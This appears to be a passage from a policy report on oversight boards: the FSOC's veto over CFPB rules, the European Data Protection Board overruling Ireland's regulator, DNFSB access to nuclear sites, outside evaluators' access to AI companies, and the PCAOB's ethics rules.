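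Before a Council member can vote to cancel the rule, the member's agency must consider the material from the petitioner and the CFPB and formally find that the rule poses a danger, at a public meeting where applicable. Heads of commissions normally vote on the Council at their own discretion, but here the other commissioners would probably have to approve the finding first.

The need for a formal finding makes it harder for two of the ten voting members to vote for cancellation. The CFPB's Director could do so only if the CFPB made the finding against its own rule. The independent insurance expert represents no agency that could make a finding, and it is unclear from the statute whether the expert can vote for cancellation without one. Both still count as members when the Council calculates the two-thirds threshold, so if neither can vote for cancellation, seven of the other eight must.

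A cancellation does not need the chair's vote, unlike the designation of a company. A stay can extend the Council's 45-day deadline until the stay ends. If a petition is filed on the tenth day and the stay runs its full length, the latest possible deadline is 100 days after publication.

Courts are better placed to correct a wrongful veto than a wrongful failure to veto. A company or consumer group that objects when the Council cancels a rule can ask a federal court to review the decision. The section provides no similar review when the Council lets a petition lapse, though a company can still sue over the rule itself.

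Congress also told the Council to adopt procedural rules for these petitions. The Congressional Research Service reports that every rule the Council has issued since 2010 concerns either its power to designate firms or freedom of information. A petitioner would therefore have no established procedure to follow. Credit Slips warned that lawsuits over procedure could use up the time available for a decision.

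### The arbitration rule of 2017

The most serious known threat to use the veto came in July 2017, over a CFPB rule on arbitration. Many banks and lenders had contract clauses that made customers take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. The rule would have stopped firms from using these clauses to block class actions, in which many customers sue together.

Keith Noreika, acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), wrote to the CFPB on 10 July to ask for the data behind the rule. He warned that lawsuits could harm the capital and reputation of banks, particularly small and medium-sized ones. CFPB director Richard Cordray replied that nobody at the OCC had raised a safety concern during the two years of work on the rule, according to CU Times' *CFPB's Cordray Says OCC Has No Right to Challenge* (2017). In his view, the OCC had therefore not met the good-faith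 condition.

Noreika wrote again on 17 July. He argued that the OCC should check the data because it was responsible for the safety of banks and the CFPB was not (Orrick, *OCC Acting Comptroller Reiterates Request for CFPB Arbitration Rule Data*, 2017). Cordray (2017) replied the next day, agreeing to share the data but calling the claim that the rule could endanger banks "plainly frivolous". He estimated that the rule would cost the whole financial system less than $1 billion a year, and noted that banks alone had made over $171 billion in profit the year before. Congress had already banned arbitration clauses in mortgages, a larger market, and no one had claimed that the ban endangered banks.

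The CFPB had also pointed out that most banks had no arbitration clauses and remained sound. Consumer Finance Monitor found this unconvincing because most banks are small and rural, and class-action lawyers rarely sue them. The blog cited the CFPB's estimate that the rule would cost firms between $2.62 billion and $5.23 billion over five years. That is at most about $1 billion a year, so the two sides disagreed less about the total cost than about who would bear it. Even if the rule had hurt some banks badly, the Council would still have had to find that it endangered the banking system as a whole.

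The CFPB published the rule on 19 July, so the deadline for a petition was Saturday 29 July. Berry reports in *OCC's Noreika backs off on challenge to CFPB arbitration rule* that the OCC let the deadline pass. In a statement the following Monday (OCC, 2017), Noreika said his economists had only begun their review and could not finish it in time. He blamed the CFPB for publishing the rule before handing over the data.

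A petition would have been hard to win even if the review had been completed. Five of the ten voting members were Democratic appointees, so at least two of them would have had to support cancellation or leave the Council. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that two of these members' terms would end that autumn, so the votes might have been available if the CFPB had published the rule later. Credit Slips argued that courts would have overturned a cancellation anyway, because the connection between class actions and financial stability was too weak.

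Congress had an easier way to stop the rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can overturn a recent regulation by a simple majority in each house and the President's signature, without finding any danger to the banks. The House voted to overturn the rule on 25 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Acting Comptroller passes on FSOC challenge to CFPB arbitration rule*, 2017), and Noreika gave this as a reason for not petitioning. The Senate followed in October (OCC, *Acting Comptroller of the Currency Issues Statement Regarding the Senate's Vote*, 2017). When the same party controls Congress and the presidency, Congress can overturn a rule itself, so the Council's narrower veto may not be needed.

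By November 2025 the Council had never voted on, stayed or set aside a CFPB rule, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The veto has since become less relevant because the bureau's own leaders want to restrain the agency. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration's plan to immediately dismiss about two thirds of the staff (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). A month later Vought, the acting director, urged a House panel to further limit the bureau's funding and authority (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). The Council's power to cancel rules is of little use when the bureau's head does not want to write any, and the Council cannot make the bureau issue or enforce them.

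### The firms the Council designated

The Council did use its power to place large non-bank firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but only briefly. Between July 2013 and December 2014 it designated three insurers (AIG, Prudential and MetLife) and one lender (GE Capital). None was still designated by the end of October 2018.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a court ruled its designation arbitrary and capricious. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal. The Council released the other three firms itself. GE Capital had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 per cent before its release in June 2016. The reasons for releasing AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018 are harder to assess, because the Council redacted much of its evidence. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation.

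Designation also had less effect than Congress intended. The Federal Reserve proposed stricter requirements for the four firms but never finalised them. There is no public record of the Council starting to designate another firm since 2014.

The Congressional Research Service offers several possible reasons. Perhaps no remaining firm is dangerous enough, though the largest have generally grown since 2018. Council members may doubt that designation reduces risk. Designation may also have been politically unsustainable, because four firms could credibly complain that the Council had singled them out, and insurers could object to federal regulation of an industry that Congress had left to the states. The Council's guidance has also changed with administrations. In 2019 the Council made designation a last resort, in 2023 it removed several of the hurdles added in 2019, and in 2025 it announced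 another review.

The Council's designations of eight payment, clearing and settlement systems have lasted since 2012. The Congressional Research Service suggests they caused less controversy because the systems kept their existing regulators and the new requirements were similar to the old ones.

Apart from its recommendation on money market funds, the Council has made little use of its other formal powers. Members have never used its procedure for settling disputes over jurisdiction, and the Federal Reserve has never used the emergency powers that need the Council's approval, such as limiting the activities of a large bank that poses a grave threat. The Council's 2022 annual report included a warning about the danger of rising interest rates, in a text box on page 38. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when rising rates contributed to three of the four largest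 bank failures in American history.

### The arithmetic of seven votes

The Council's voting rule may partly explain its inactivity. Suppose each of ten members favours cancelling a rule with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Of the 1,024 equally likely voting patterns, 386 contain at least six votes for cancellation and 176 contain at least seven. The Council would cancel the rule 38 per cent of the time if it needed a simple majority, and 17 per cent of the time if it needed seven votes.

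If the seven must include the chair, the chair and at least six of the other nine members have to agree. The probability of that is 0.5 × 130/512, or 13 per cent. If the supervised agency has a seat and always votes no, seven of the other nine must agree, which happens 9 per cent of the time.

Real members often share a superior or a briefing, so their votes are correlated. The simplest way to model this is to suppose that a single coin toss sometimes decides every vote, and that otherwise each member tosses a separate coin. The table shows how often the board acts.

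| Votes needed | Independent votes | One toss decides half the time | One toss always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Seven of ten | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| Seven of ten, including the chair | 13% | 31% | 50% |
| Seven, and the supervised agency always votes no | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| Seven, and two members can never vote yes | 4% | 27% | 50% |

The last row applies if the insurance expert cannot vote to cancel a CFPB rule. In the last two rows, the shared toss decides only the votes of the members who could vote yes.

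A voting threshold matters less as votes become more correlated. If all the members who can vote yes follow the same person, requiring seven votes protects the agency no better than requiring one. The supermajority requirement is therefore a weak safeguard against a president who can dismiss most of the Council.

Correlated voting can also make action impossible. If five members from one party always oppose five from the other, the board can never reach six votes, let alone seven. If two seats then pass to the party that favours cancellation, it has seven votes and the board can act every time. In 2017, replacing two Democratic appointees could likewise have changed the outcome if members had voted on party lines. The protection that the fixed threshold gave the CFPB therefore depended on who held the seats.

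The probability of 0.5 is also an assumption. A board that rarely sees a rule worth cancelling should rarely cancel one, so the Council's lack of vetoes does not prove that its threshold is too high.

### A European board that can force action

The European Data Protection Board includes the heads of the EU countries' data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. When a company handles personal data in several countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base usually leads the case. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has its main European base in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads its cases.

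The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Any of them can raise a reasoned objection, for example that the draft overlooks a violation or that the proposed penalty breaks the law. If the lead authority does not accept the objection and cannot reach agreement, it must refer the dispute to the Board. The Board's decision binds the lead authority, which generally has one month to issue its own final decision.

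The Board needs a two-thirds majority at first. If it cannot reach one in time, a simple majority is enough, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. A minority can therefore delay a decision but not block it. On the Council, a minority can block a petition, because petitions lapse when too few members agree in time.

The Board has substantially changed penalties in Ireland. In the WhatsApp case, which was about how clearly the company told people what it did with their data, eight authorities objected to the Irish draft. The Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022) describes the Board's ruling of July 2021 as a "clear instruction" to increase the fine. The table compares the Irish drafts with the final fines, using figures from the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021), the European Data Protection Board's *Facebook and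 Instagram decisions* (2023) and the National Centre for Personal Data Protection's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Fine after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising, 2022 | Up to €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising, 2022 | Up to €23 million | €180 million |
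| Facebook, data transfers to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The larger fines show that the Board can substantially change a regulator's decision over the regulator's objections, but they do not prove that the Irish drafts were wrong or that industry had captured the Irish regulator. In the two advertising cases, part of each fine was for an additional violation, because the Board also found that Meta had no legal basis for using people's data as it did. In the transfers case, the Irish regulator had proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers and considered anything further disproportionate, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*.

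The Board's members were also willing to overrule a colleague. On 5 December 2022 they decided the two advertising cases and another WhatsApp case. *72nd Plenary meeting* (European Data Protection Board, 2023) records the same vote among EU members in each case, with 25 in favour, one against and two abstaining. The members had no common superior to tell them how to vote, and they may have agreed because the cases were similar and the evidence was strong.

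This record is evidence against the worry that agency heads who meet repeatedly will avoid criticising one another. The procedure may help, because a single authority can force a dispute onto the agenda and the Board must resolve it. On the Council, by contrast, a member who dislikes a CFPB rule can let the deadline pass.

### What the EU courts allowed

The Irish regulator increased the advertising fines as the Board instructed. The Board also ordered it to open new investigations into Meta's data processing, partly because the regulator had not examined the use of sensitive data. The regulator thought this order might be an "overreach" and decided to go to court, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023).

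In January 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the Irish regulator's challenge to the European Data Protection Board's order to investigate further. The court held in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025) that an authority can object to what a lead authority's draft decision leaves out as well as to what it contains. If the Board could not order further investigation in such cases, a lead authority could avoid review of a possible violation by never looking into it. The court also rejected the claim that the order violated the Irish regulator's independence. It reasoned that independent authorities can be subject to scrutiny as long as the bodies scrutinising them are also independent.

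The ruling left the Irish regulator some freedom. The Board can decide what an investigation must cover, but not how the regulator conducts it. Except in urgent cases, the regulator also need not put the new investigation ahead of its other work. A board can therefore order an agency to act and still wait a long time for results. A fine is easier to enforce, because the final decision is due within a month and anyone can see the amount.

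The next ruling gave companies a way to challenge the Board itself. WhatsApp had sued the Board over the 2021 decision, but in 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case because it considered the decision an intermediate step. It told WhatsApp to challenge the Irish regulator's final decision in a national court instead. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 10 February 2026. It ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that WhatsApp can sue the Board directly because the Board's findings bound the Irish regulator and left it no discretion.

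The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the law back to the General Court, so the €225 million fine was still in dispute more than four years after the Board's decision. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports that WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority" that should be accountable to the courts. A board that effectively makes an agency's decisions has to be ready to defend them in court, which takes lawyers, money and a good record of its reasons.

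### Two kinds of error

A board with a veto can block a good decision or let a bad one through. Making one of these mistakes less likely usually makes the other more likely, unless the members' judgement improves.

Suppose ten members each judge a rule correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and vote accordingly. The table shows how often the board makes each mistake.

| Default and threshold | Bad rules that take effect | Good rules that the board blocks |
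|---|---|---|
| Rule stands unless five members cancel it | 5% | 15% |
| Rule stands unless six cancel it | 15% | 5% |
| Rule stands unless seven cancel it | 35% | 1% |
| Rule waits until seven approve it | 1% | 35% |

Raising the threshold for cancelling a rule from six votes to seven protects nearly all good rules, but more than doubles the share of bad ones that survive. If rules instead need seven votes to take effect, the two error rates swap, and the board blocks good rules as often as it previously let bad ones survive. A supermajority requirement therefore favours the agency when its rules stand by default, and its opponents when its rules need approval.

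If the supervised agency always votes against cancelling its own rules, 54 per cent of bad rules survive a seven-vote threshold. For the CFPB, a bad rule here means one that endangers the financial system. The real share would probably be higher, because the Financial Stability Oversight Council can act only if another agency petitions it.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what share of the rules reaching the board are bad. If half are bad, requiring seven votes to cancel a rule instead of six is worthwhile only when blocking a good rule does more than about five times as much harm as passing a bad one. But if only one in ten is bad, seven votes are better than six even when both mistakes are equally harmful, because a narrow majority for cancellation is then more likely to result from members' errors than from a bad rule.

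Congress may have had good reason to expect few dangerous CFPB rules. Consumer protection rules often cost banks money, and other regulators may object on their banks' behalf, but a rule can reduce profits without threatening the banking system. A high threshold for overriding rules makes sense when few rules are dangerous. It makes less sense when a single bad decision could do irreversible damage, because allowing that decision could do more harm than blocking many good ones.

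None of these thresholds helps if all members make the same mistakes. If every member votes according to the same judgement, and that judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, the board passes 30 per cent of bad rules and blocks 30 per cent of good ones, whether it needs five votes or seven.

A stay partly solves this problem, because it lets the board gather evidence before it chooses. But it blocks good rules as well as bad ones while it lasts, and a chair who can impose a stay alone can delay a rule for 90 days even when there is no prospect of getting the seven votes needed to cancel that rule.

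### Does an unused veto deter?

The power to veto can affect an agency's decisions even if it is never used, because the agency may change its plans in advance to avoid a veto. Suppose an agency values its preferred rule at 100, a milder rule at 80 and a cancelled rule at zero, and is sure that the board would accept the milder one. If the agency thinks the board would cancel the preferred rule with probability p, the expected value of proposing that rule is 100 × (1 − p). The agency will choose the milder rule if p is above 20 per cent.

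If there is a 30 per cent chance that the board would veto the agency's preferred rule, the agency issues the milder rule and the board has nothing to cancel. If the chance is 2 per cent, the agency issues its preferred rule and the board will almost certainly let it stand. The board's record is therefore likely to show no vetoes in either case, even though the power to veto changed the agency's behaviour only in the first.

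The difference should appear in how agencies respond to threats to use the power. A larger budget request followed ONDCP's threat over drug treatment, but the OCC's threat in 2017 had no comparable result. The CFPB went ahead with publication, Cordray publicly dismissed the threat, and the OCC missed its own deadline.

This is evidence that the Council's veto was a weak deterrent, but it is only one case. Cordray had signed the rule before Noreika's first letter, so the threat came too late to influence its text. The bureau may also have softened other rules to avoid a dispute, and such changes would be hard to detect from outside. But if Cordray was right that the OCC raised no safety concern in two years of work, the OCC was not quietly using the veto as leverage during that time. The lack of procedural rules and the doubtful prospects in court also weakened the threat.

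The Council's designations provide some evidence that a board can change behaviour by using its powers. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, claimed in 2019 that designation had encouraged the firms to reduce their risks. GE Capital's sale of $272 billion in assets fits that claim, though the company may have had other reasons to shrink. Prudential's growth fits it less well.

The European Data Protection Board shows how a credible power to override decisions could influence authorities even without a vote. The General Court noted that, in one case, the French authority responded to objections to its draft by investigating further instead of sending the dispute to the Board. The court also pointed out that a lead authority can avoid reopening a case by investigating every relevant aspect from the start. An authority has more reason to do this once it has seen the Board overrule another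 authority.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes protected vetoes over military uses of AI research. Its simple model assumes that a binding veto will be enforced, but the Council's record gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Congress could make the Council's veto more usable without lowering the threshold. It could start the ten-day period only when the CFPB has handed over its data, so that petitioners would not have to either miss the deadline or file without evidence. It could also require a recorded vote on every petition, which would show whether the members had considered and rejected it or merely let it lapse. But an agency that wanted to delay a rule could keep asking for more data, and frequent petitions would take up the time of members who also run their own agencies. A fixed limit on data requests and a requirement that two agencies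 support each petition would reduce these problems, although the two-agency requirement would also make it easier for the CFPB's allies to keep a justified petition from reaching a vote.

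## Access to information and expert staff

In 2017, the acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said late data had kept him from challenging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's arbitration rule. A board that learns only what its agency tells it has the same problem with every decision, because it cannot judge which ones call for a veto, a budget cut or a public warning.

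Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a year, ten of them dangerous, and describes all 100 to its board as safe. The board can't tell from these descriptions which decisions are dangerous, so it can approve all 100 or block all 100, including the 90 safe ones. Now suppose the board hires an inspector who flags 80 per cent of dangerous decisions but also mistakenly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If the board blocks whatever the inspector flags, it stops eight dangerous decisions and nine safe ones. The board has the same veto in both cases, but it needs the inspector to use it well.

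### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for problems itself or rely on other people to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares the first method to police patrols and the second to fire alarms. The paper is about Congress, but boards have the same choice.

In police-patrol oversight, the overseer reads documents, commissions studies, visits sites and holds hearings. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as centralised, active and direct, but costly. Inspectors spend much of their time where nothing is wrong, and they miss what happens at places they do not visit.

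In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal procedures they need to watch an agency and complain about it. This is less work for the overseer because other people do most of the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that a Congress that rarely inspects agencies is not necessarily neglecting them. But this method misses dangers that citizens and interest groups cannot see. Complaints also come mostly from people who are organised, so an overseer who relies on complaints may hear more from a regulated industry than from the public.

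Complaints and inspections can complement each other. Suppose 100 sites each have one serious fault. At 50 of them, people nearby can notice the fault, and 60 per cent of these faults are reported. At the other 50, nobody will notice anything until there is an accident. Complaints therefore reveal 30 visible faults and no hidden ones. The board can also inspect 20 sites, and finds the fault in 80 per cent of its inspections. If it picks sites at random, it finds eight hidden faults and about three visible ones that nobody had reported. If it inspects only sites where faults are likely to be hidden, it finds 16 hidden faults. But choosing those sites requires staff who understand the technology.

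### Inspectors at nuclear weapons sites

The Energy Department owns the American nuclear weapons sites, pays contractors to run them and regulates their safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after nuclear accidents elsewhere made legislators doubt that the department could supervise itself. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 facilities on ten sites. It has about 110 staff, roughly 65 per cent of them in technical posts.

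The DNFSB stations resident inspectors at five of the sites, usually two at each. They watch operations day to day and write weekly reports, which the DNFSB publishes. DNFSB engineers write monthly reports on the other five sites. The DNFSB also has a programme through which workers and members of the public can report safety concerns.

Technical staff can notice problems that a lay board member would miss. Designers of a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina assumed that workers would sense a spill or fire and leave before they were exposed to radiation. The DNFSB pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and demanded a written report and a briefing.

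Like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the DNFSB cannot order the agency it oversees to change anything. It cannot write safety rules or fine anyone who breaks them. But GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) explains that the Energy Secretary must provide any report the DNFSB requires and must answer its formal recommendations in writing. The Secretary has to accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, publish the reasons in the Federal Register, and send them to Congress. A rejection therefore leaves a public record that critics can use if an accident follows. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the department must prepare a plan and complete it within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

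### The order of 2018

For years, department staff followed a manual that told them to cooperate fully with the DNFSB. The DNFSB had helped to write the manual's first version. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, having shown the DNFSB a draft only 18 days earlier.

The department had some reason to revise the manual. Directors of the national laboratories had complained in 2017 that the DNFSB had in effect become the regulator of all the department's operations, including some unrelated to national security. The manual also said that the DNFSB could reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute does not give it. But the new order restricted access that the law guaranteed, as the table shows.

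| Issue | Before the order | Under the order | After the law of December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what information the DNFSB needs | The DNFSB | The department | The DNFSB |
| Drafts and internal deliberations | The law contained no exemption | The department could withhold them | The DNFSB has a right to them |
| Less hazardous nuclear facilities | Open to the DNFSB | Exempt from its oversight | Open, whatever their hazard category |
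| Safety of workers on site | Covered in practice | Excluded | Covered expressly |

The department excluded workers by defining the "public" as people beyond a site's boundary. Yet since 1990 the DNFSB had made at least seven recommendations about workers' safety, and the department had accepted all of them without questioning the board's authority to make them. In 2018 the Secretary denied that the order weakened oversight, but GAO found that several of its provisions were inconsistent with the statute.

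Staff at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2018) estimated that the Department of Energy's order could limit the board's oversight to 29 per cent of the department's defence nuclear facilities. In its briefing on the order, the department said that contractors should answer the board only when a departmental liaison formally told them to. This would have let the department control what inspectors could learn from contractors.

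The DNFSB also lost access to some meetings. Its staff had long attended safety deliberations at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, but the NNSA began to exclude them in 2018. Officials may speak more freely when no outsider is present, but an overseer who sees only their final report may never learn what they disagreed about. In April 2019 a DNFSB member, Joyce Connery, said that staff at an unnamed site had been refused entry to meetings twice in a row, according to Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*.

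Congress responded in December 2019 with a law that gave the DNFSB "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. Both agencies must also tell Congress twice a year about any written requests for information that the Secretary has refused. In June 2020 the department issued a revised order without the provisions GAO had found inconsistent with the statute.

### What changed at the sites

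An oversight board with a legal right to documents may still receive them too late to use. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration's office required five senior managers to review every document before it went to the headquarters of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The office's median response time rose markedly after May 2018, although it received only about 550 requests in three and a half years. The Department of Energy's environmental office at the same site received about 3,700 requests and answered the vast majority. It let contractors reply directly to the board as long as they kept the office informed.

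At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the positions were reversed, with the NNSA letting contractors reply directly while the environmental office sent every document through one central reviewer and answered more slowly. This suggests that approval procedures, rather than the secrecy of weapons work, caused much of the delay. In 2020 the DNFSB twice complained to the Secretary about overdue requests, and most or all of the missing information arrived soon afterwards. Senior officials said they had not known about the delays. An access law could reduce such delays by setting deadlines and naming an official who must answer for missed ones.

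The DNFSB had its clearest success at Pantex. In February 2019 it made a recommendation about the safety of work with nuclear explosives there. The department wrote its plan without consulting the DNFSB, which found the plan inadequate and repeated its recommendation. After a public meeting in December 2019, the department agreed to write a new plan, and the DNFSB was satisfied with it in September 2020. The DNFSB closed the recommendation in January 2025.

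Other cases support the objection that a board without enforcement power cannot make an agency act. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that by October 2024 it had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan for a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety rules. It then announced delays to three deliverables. In 2024 the DNFSB warned that nobody had established whether geological faults running through an underground weapons laboratory in Nevada could move in an earthquake. The department replied that the NNSA was planning to investigate. The DNFSB said no substantive action had followed, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).

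These cases cannot show how many accidents the DNFSB prevented, because nobody knows what the department would have done without it. With the power to stop work, the DNFSB might have got faster results in Nevada, but it would also have shared responsibility for running the weapons programme, which is roughly what the laboratory directors had complained about.

The DNFSB lost its quorum in January 2025, when Connery's retirement left two of the five seats filled. In October a second departure left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The law that restored the DNFSB's access in 2019 also stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, which made vacancies more likely.

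GAO warned that a one-member board could lose its power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The department could then ignore the DNFSB's advice without publicly giving its reasons. DNFSB officials also feared that the department would take their letters less seriously. But the staff kept working. The department says it provided over 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in the 2025 financial year, for most of which the DNFSB lacked a quorum. In October 2025 the DNFSB sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). A board can keep learning about an agency after losing most of its means of making the agency respond.

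### Second sources of information

A board can check an agency's account in several ways, but secrecy weakens all of them.

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access to documents and sites | Original records and direct observation | The agency can delay | The agency may control who gets a clearance |
| Subpoena | A legal order to produce evidence or testify | The board must know what to ask for, and a court fight takes time | Judges may defer to claims of national security |
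| The board's own technical staff | The ability to spot errors and omissions | Experts are scarce and may want jobs in the industry | Vetting shrinks the pool and slows hiring |
| Protected whistleblowers | Facts that managers want to hide | They see only part of the picture and may be mistaken | They risk prosecution if they tell the wrong person |
| Inspectors general, who audit an agency from inside | Knowledge of the agency's files and habits | The government they investigate may be able to dismiss them | The public may see only a censored report |
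| Outside laboratories | A test that the agency did not run | They need samples, equipment and money | Few have cleared staff and secure premises |

These sources are most useful when they do not all depend on the same official. Under the 2019 law, the Energy Secretary can still deny information to anyone who lacks a clearance or access authorisation from the Secretary, or who does not need the information for their duties. The DNFSB argued that this applies to individuals, not to the DNFSB as a whole, while some department lawyers suggested that it gave the Secretary more discretion. The two agencies later signed a memorandum of understanding on access. A legislature could avoid such a dispute by having another body grant clearances to a board's staff.

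Secrecy can also prevent one affected group from raising the alarm while another still can. In late 2025 and early 2026 the department rewrote safety orders for experimental commercial reactors, which fall outside the DNFSB's remit. It shared them with the companies it was regulating but not with the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The companies could object to requirements they disliked, but people living near the reactors did not know the orders had changed.

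NPR obtained more than a dozen of the orders and calculated that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the original text. The new orders also raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation must begin. The department said the changes removed unnecessary rules without endangering safety, and that it expected to publish the orders later in 2026. Outside experts could not judge whether the shorter rules were weaker until someone gave them a copy.

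### Access to AI companies

Outside evaluators usually need a company's permission to test its AI system, and they often need to use its computers. In the United States, companies grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Much like the Energy Department under Order 140.1, the company decides what its overseer needs to see. It can also give an evaluator less access to the next model if it dislikes what they reported about the last one.

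*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields including finance, health care and environmental protection. Every system gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, such as entering a building or inspecting accounts, rather than leaving access to the discretion of the company being examined. Outsiders who wanted to examine AI products had struggled to get comparable access.

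Their study also shows why an official tester needs competition. For years the US government's standards institute tested facial recognition systems without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published their own audit. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

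People affected by facial recognition errors can complain about them. But AI systems can have dangerous abilities that ordinary users never encounter, and a company may use its most capable system internally before outsiders know it exists. Public complaints will not reveal these dangers, although employees might. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access to internal systems as well as released ones. They propose multi-year agreements that bind companies to provide money and access, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either.

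An evaluator who runs tests on a company's computers must also trust that the company has supplied the right model. The version that customers use may have different safeguards, or may change a week later. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore rely on continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model once. Resident inspectors could help, as they do at the nuclear sites, if they had the right to read test records, attend safety meetings and talk to engineers without a manager present. Companies would legitimately worry about trade secrets and stolen models, so inspectors would need strict rules on what they could copy or take away.

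Expert staff may be harder to secure than legal access to information. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier systems to be the scarcest resource, and note that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Companies could lend engineers to build testing tools. But evaluators who hope to join these companies have a reason to be lenient, as some patent examiners were towards their future employers. Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a distinct profession through stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in return for public service.

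Tests of frontier AI may also produce findings that help an attacker, such as a working method for breaking into a power grid. A government would have good reason to classify them. But classification can extend beyond the details of an attack to the fact that a model failed its test, and then nobody outside can ask why the company released it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security designations expand when nobody has defined their limits. They recommend setting three levels of disclosure before testing begins: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

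A board that oversees an AI regulator is one step further from the evidence than the regulator, so it would need the right to see the regulator's raw test results, including those from models that passed. Some of its members or staff would need security clearance to read classified results. The board would also need the power to commission its own tests. Otherwise it could check whether the regulator had followed its procedures, but not whether the regulator's conclusions were right.

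## Rules that protect the board itself

When an oversight board employs expert inspectors and holds confidential files, the organisations it watches have a reason to win over its people. Boards try to prevent this with rules on what members and staff may own, where they may work afterwards and what they must publish. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American company auditors, has detailed rules like these, and some of its staff broke them in a scandal that led to criminal charges. The PCAOB is itself a supervised agency, but its members and inspectors face the same temptations as those of an oversight board, because they know things that the firms they examine would pay to learn.

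### How Congress built the audit regulator

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals. According to a Senate report quoted in the Federal Register (2024), public companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, but 150 times a year in 1999 and 2000.

Under the U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement*, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members for five-year terms. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. One of these two may chair the board only after at least five years away from practice. Members work full time and may not take any money from an audit firm except a fixed pension. A vacancy does not reduce the PCAOB's powers, so it is less likely to lapse than a board whose statute sets a quorum.

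The statute allows the SEC to remove a PCAOB member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The SEC can therefore dismiss members at will.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee. For 2026, public companies were to pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026). Audit firms cannot weaken the PCAOB by withholding this money.

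The SEC also has final authority over the PCAOB's penalties, subject to court review. Under the U.S. Code (2019), it can reduce or cancel a penalty, or increase one that it finds inadequate. When a firm asks the SEC to review a penalty, the penalty is on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise.

### What the ethics code covers

The table shows the main conflict rules in the PCAOB's *Ethics Code* (2003), and what they still permit.

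| Subject | Rule | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Members and staff may have no financial interest in an audit firm | Owning shares in companies whose audits the PCAOB inspects, with disclosure |
| Past employers | For their first 12 months, they stay out of decisions that materially affect an employer they left within the previous five years | Joining such decisions later, if no other conflict remains |
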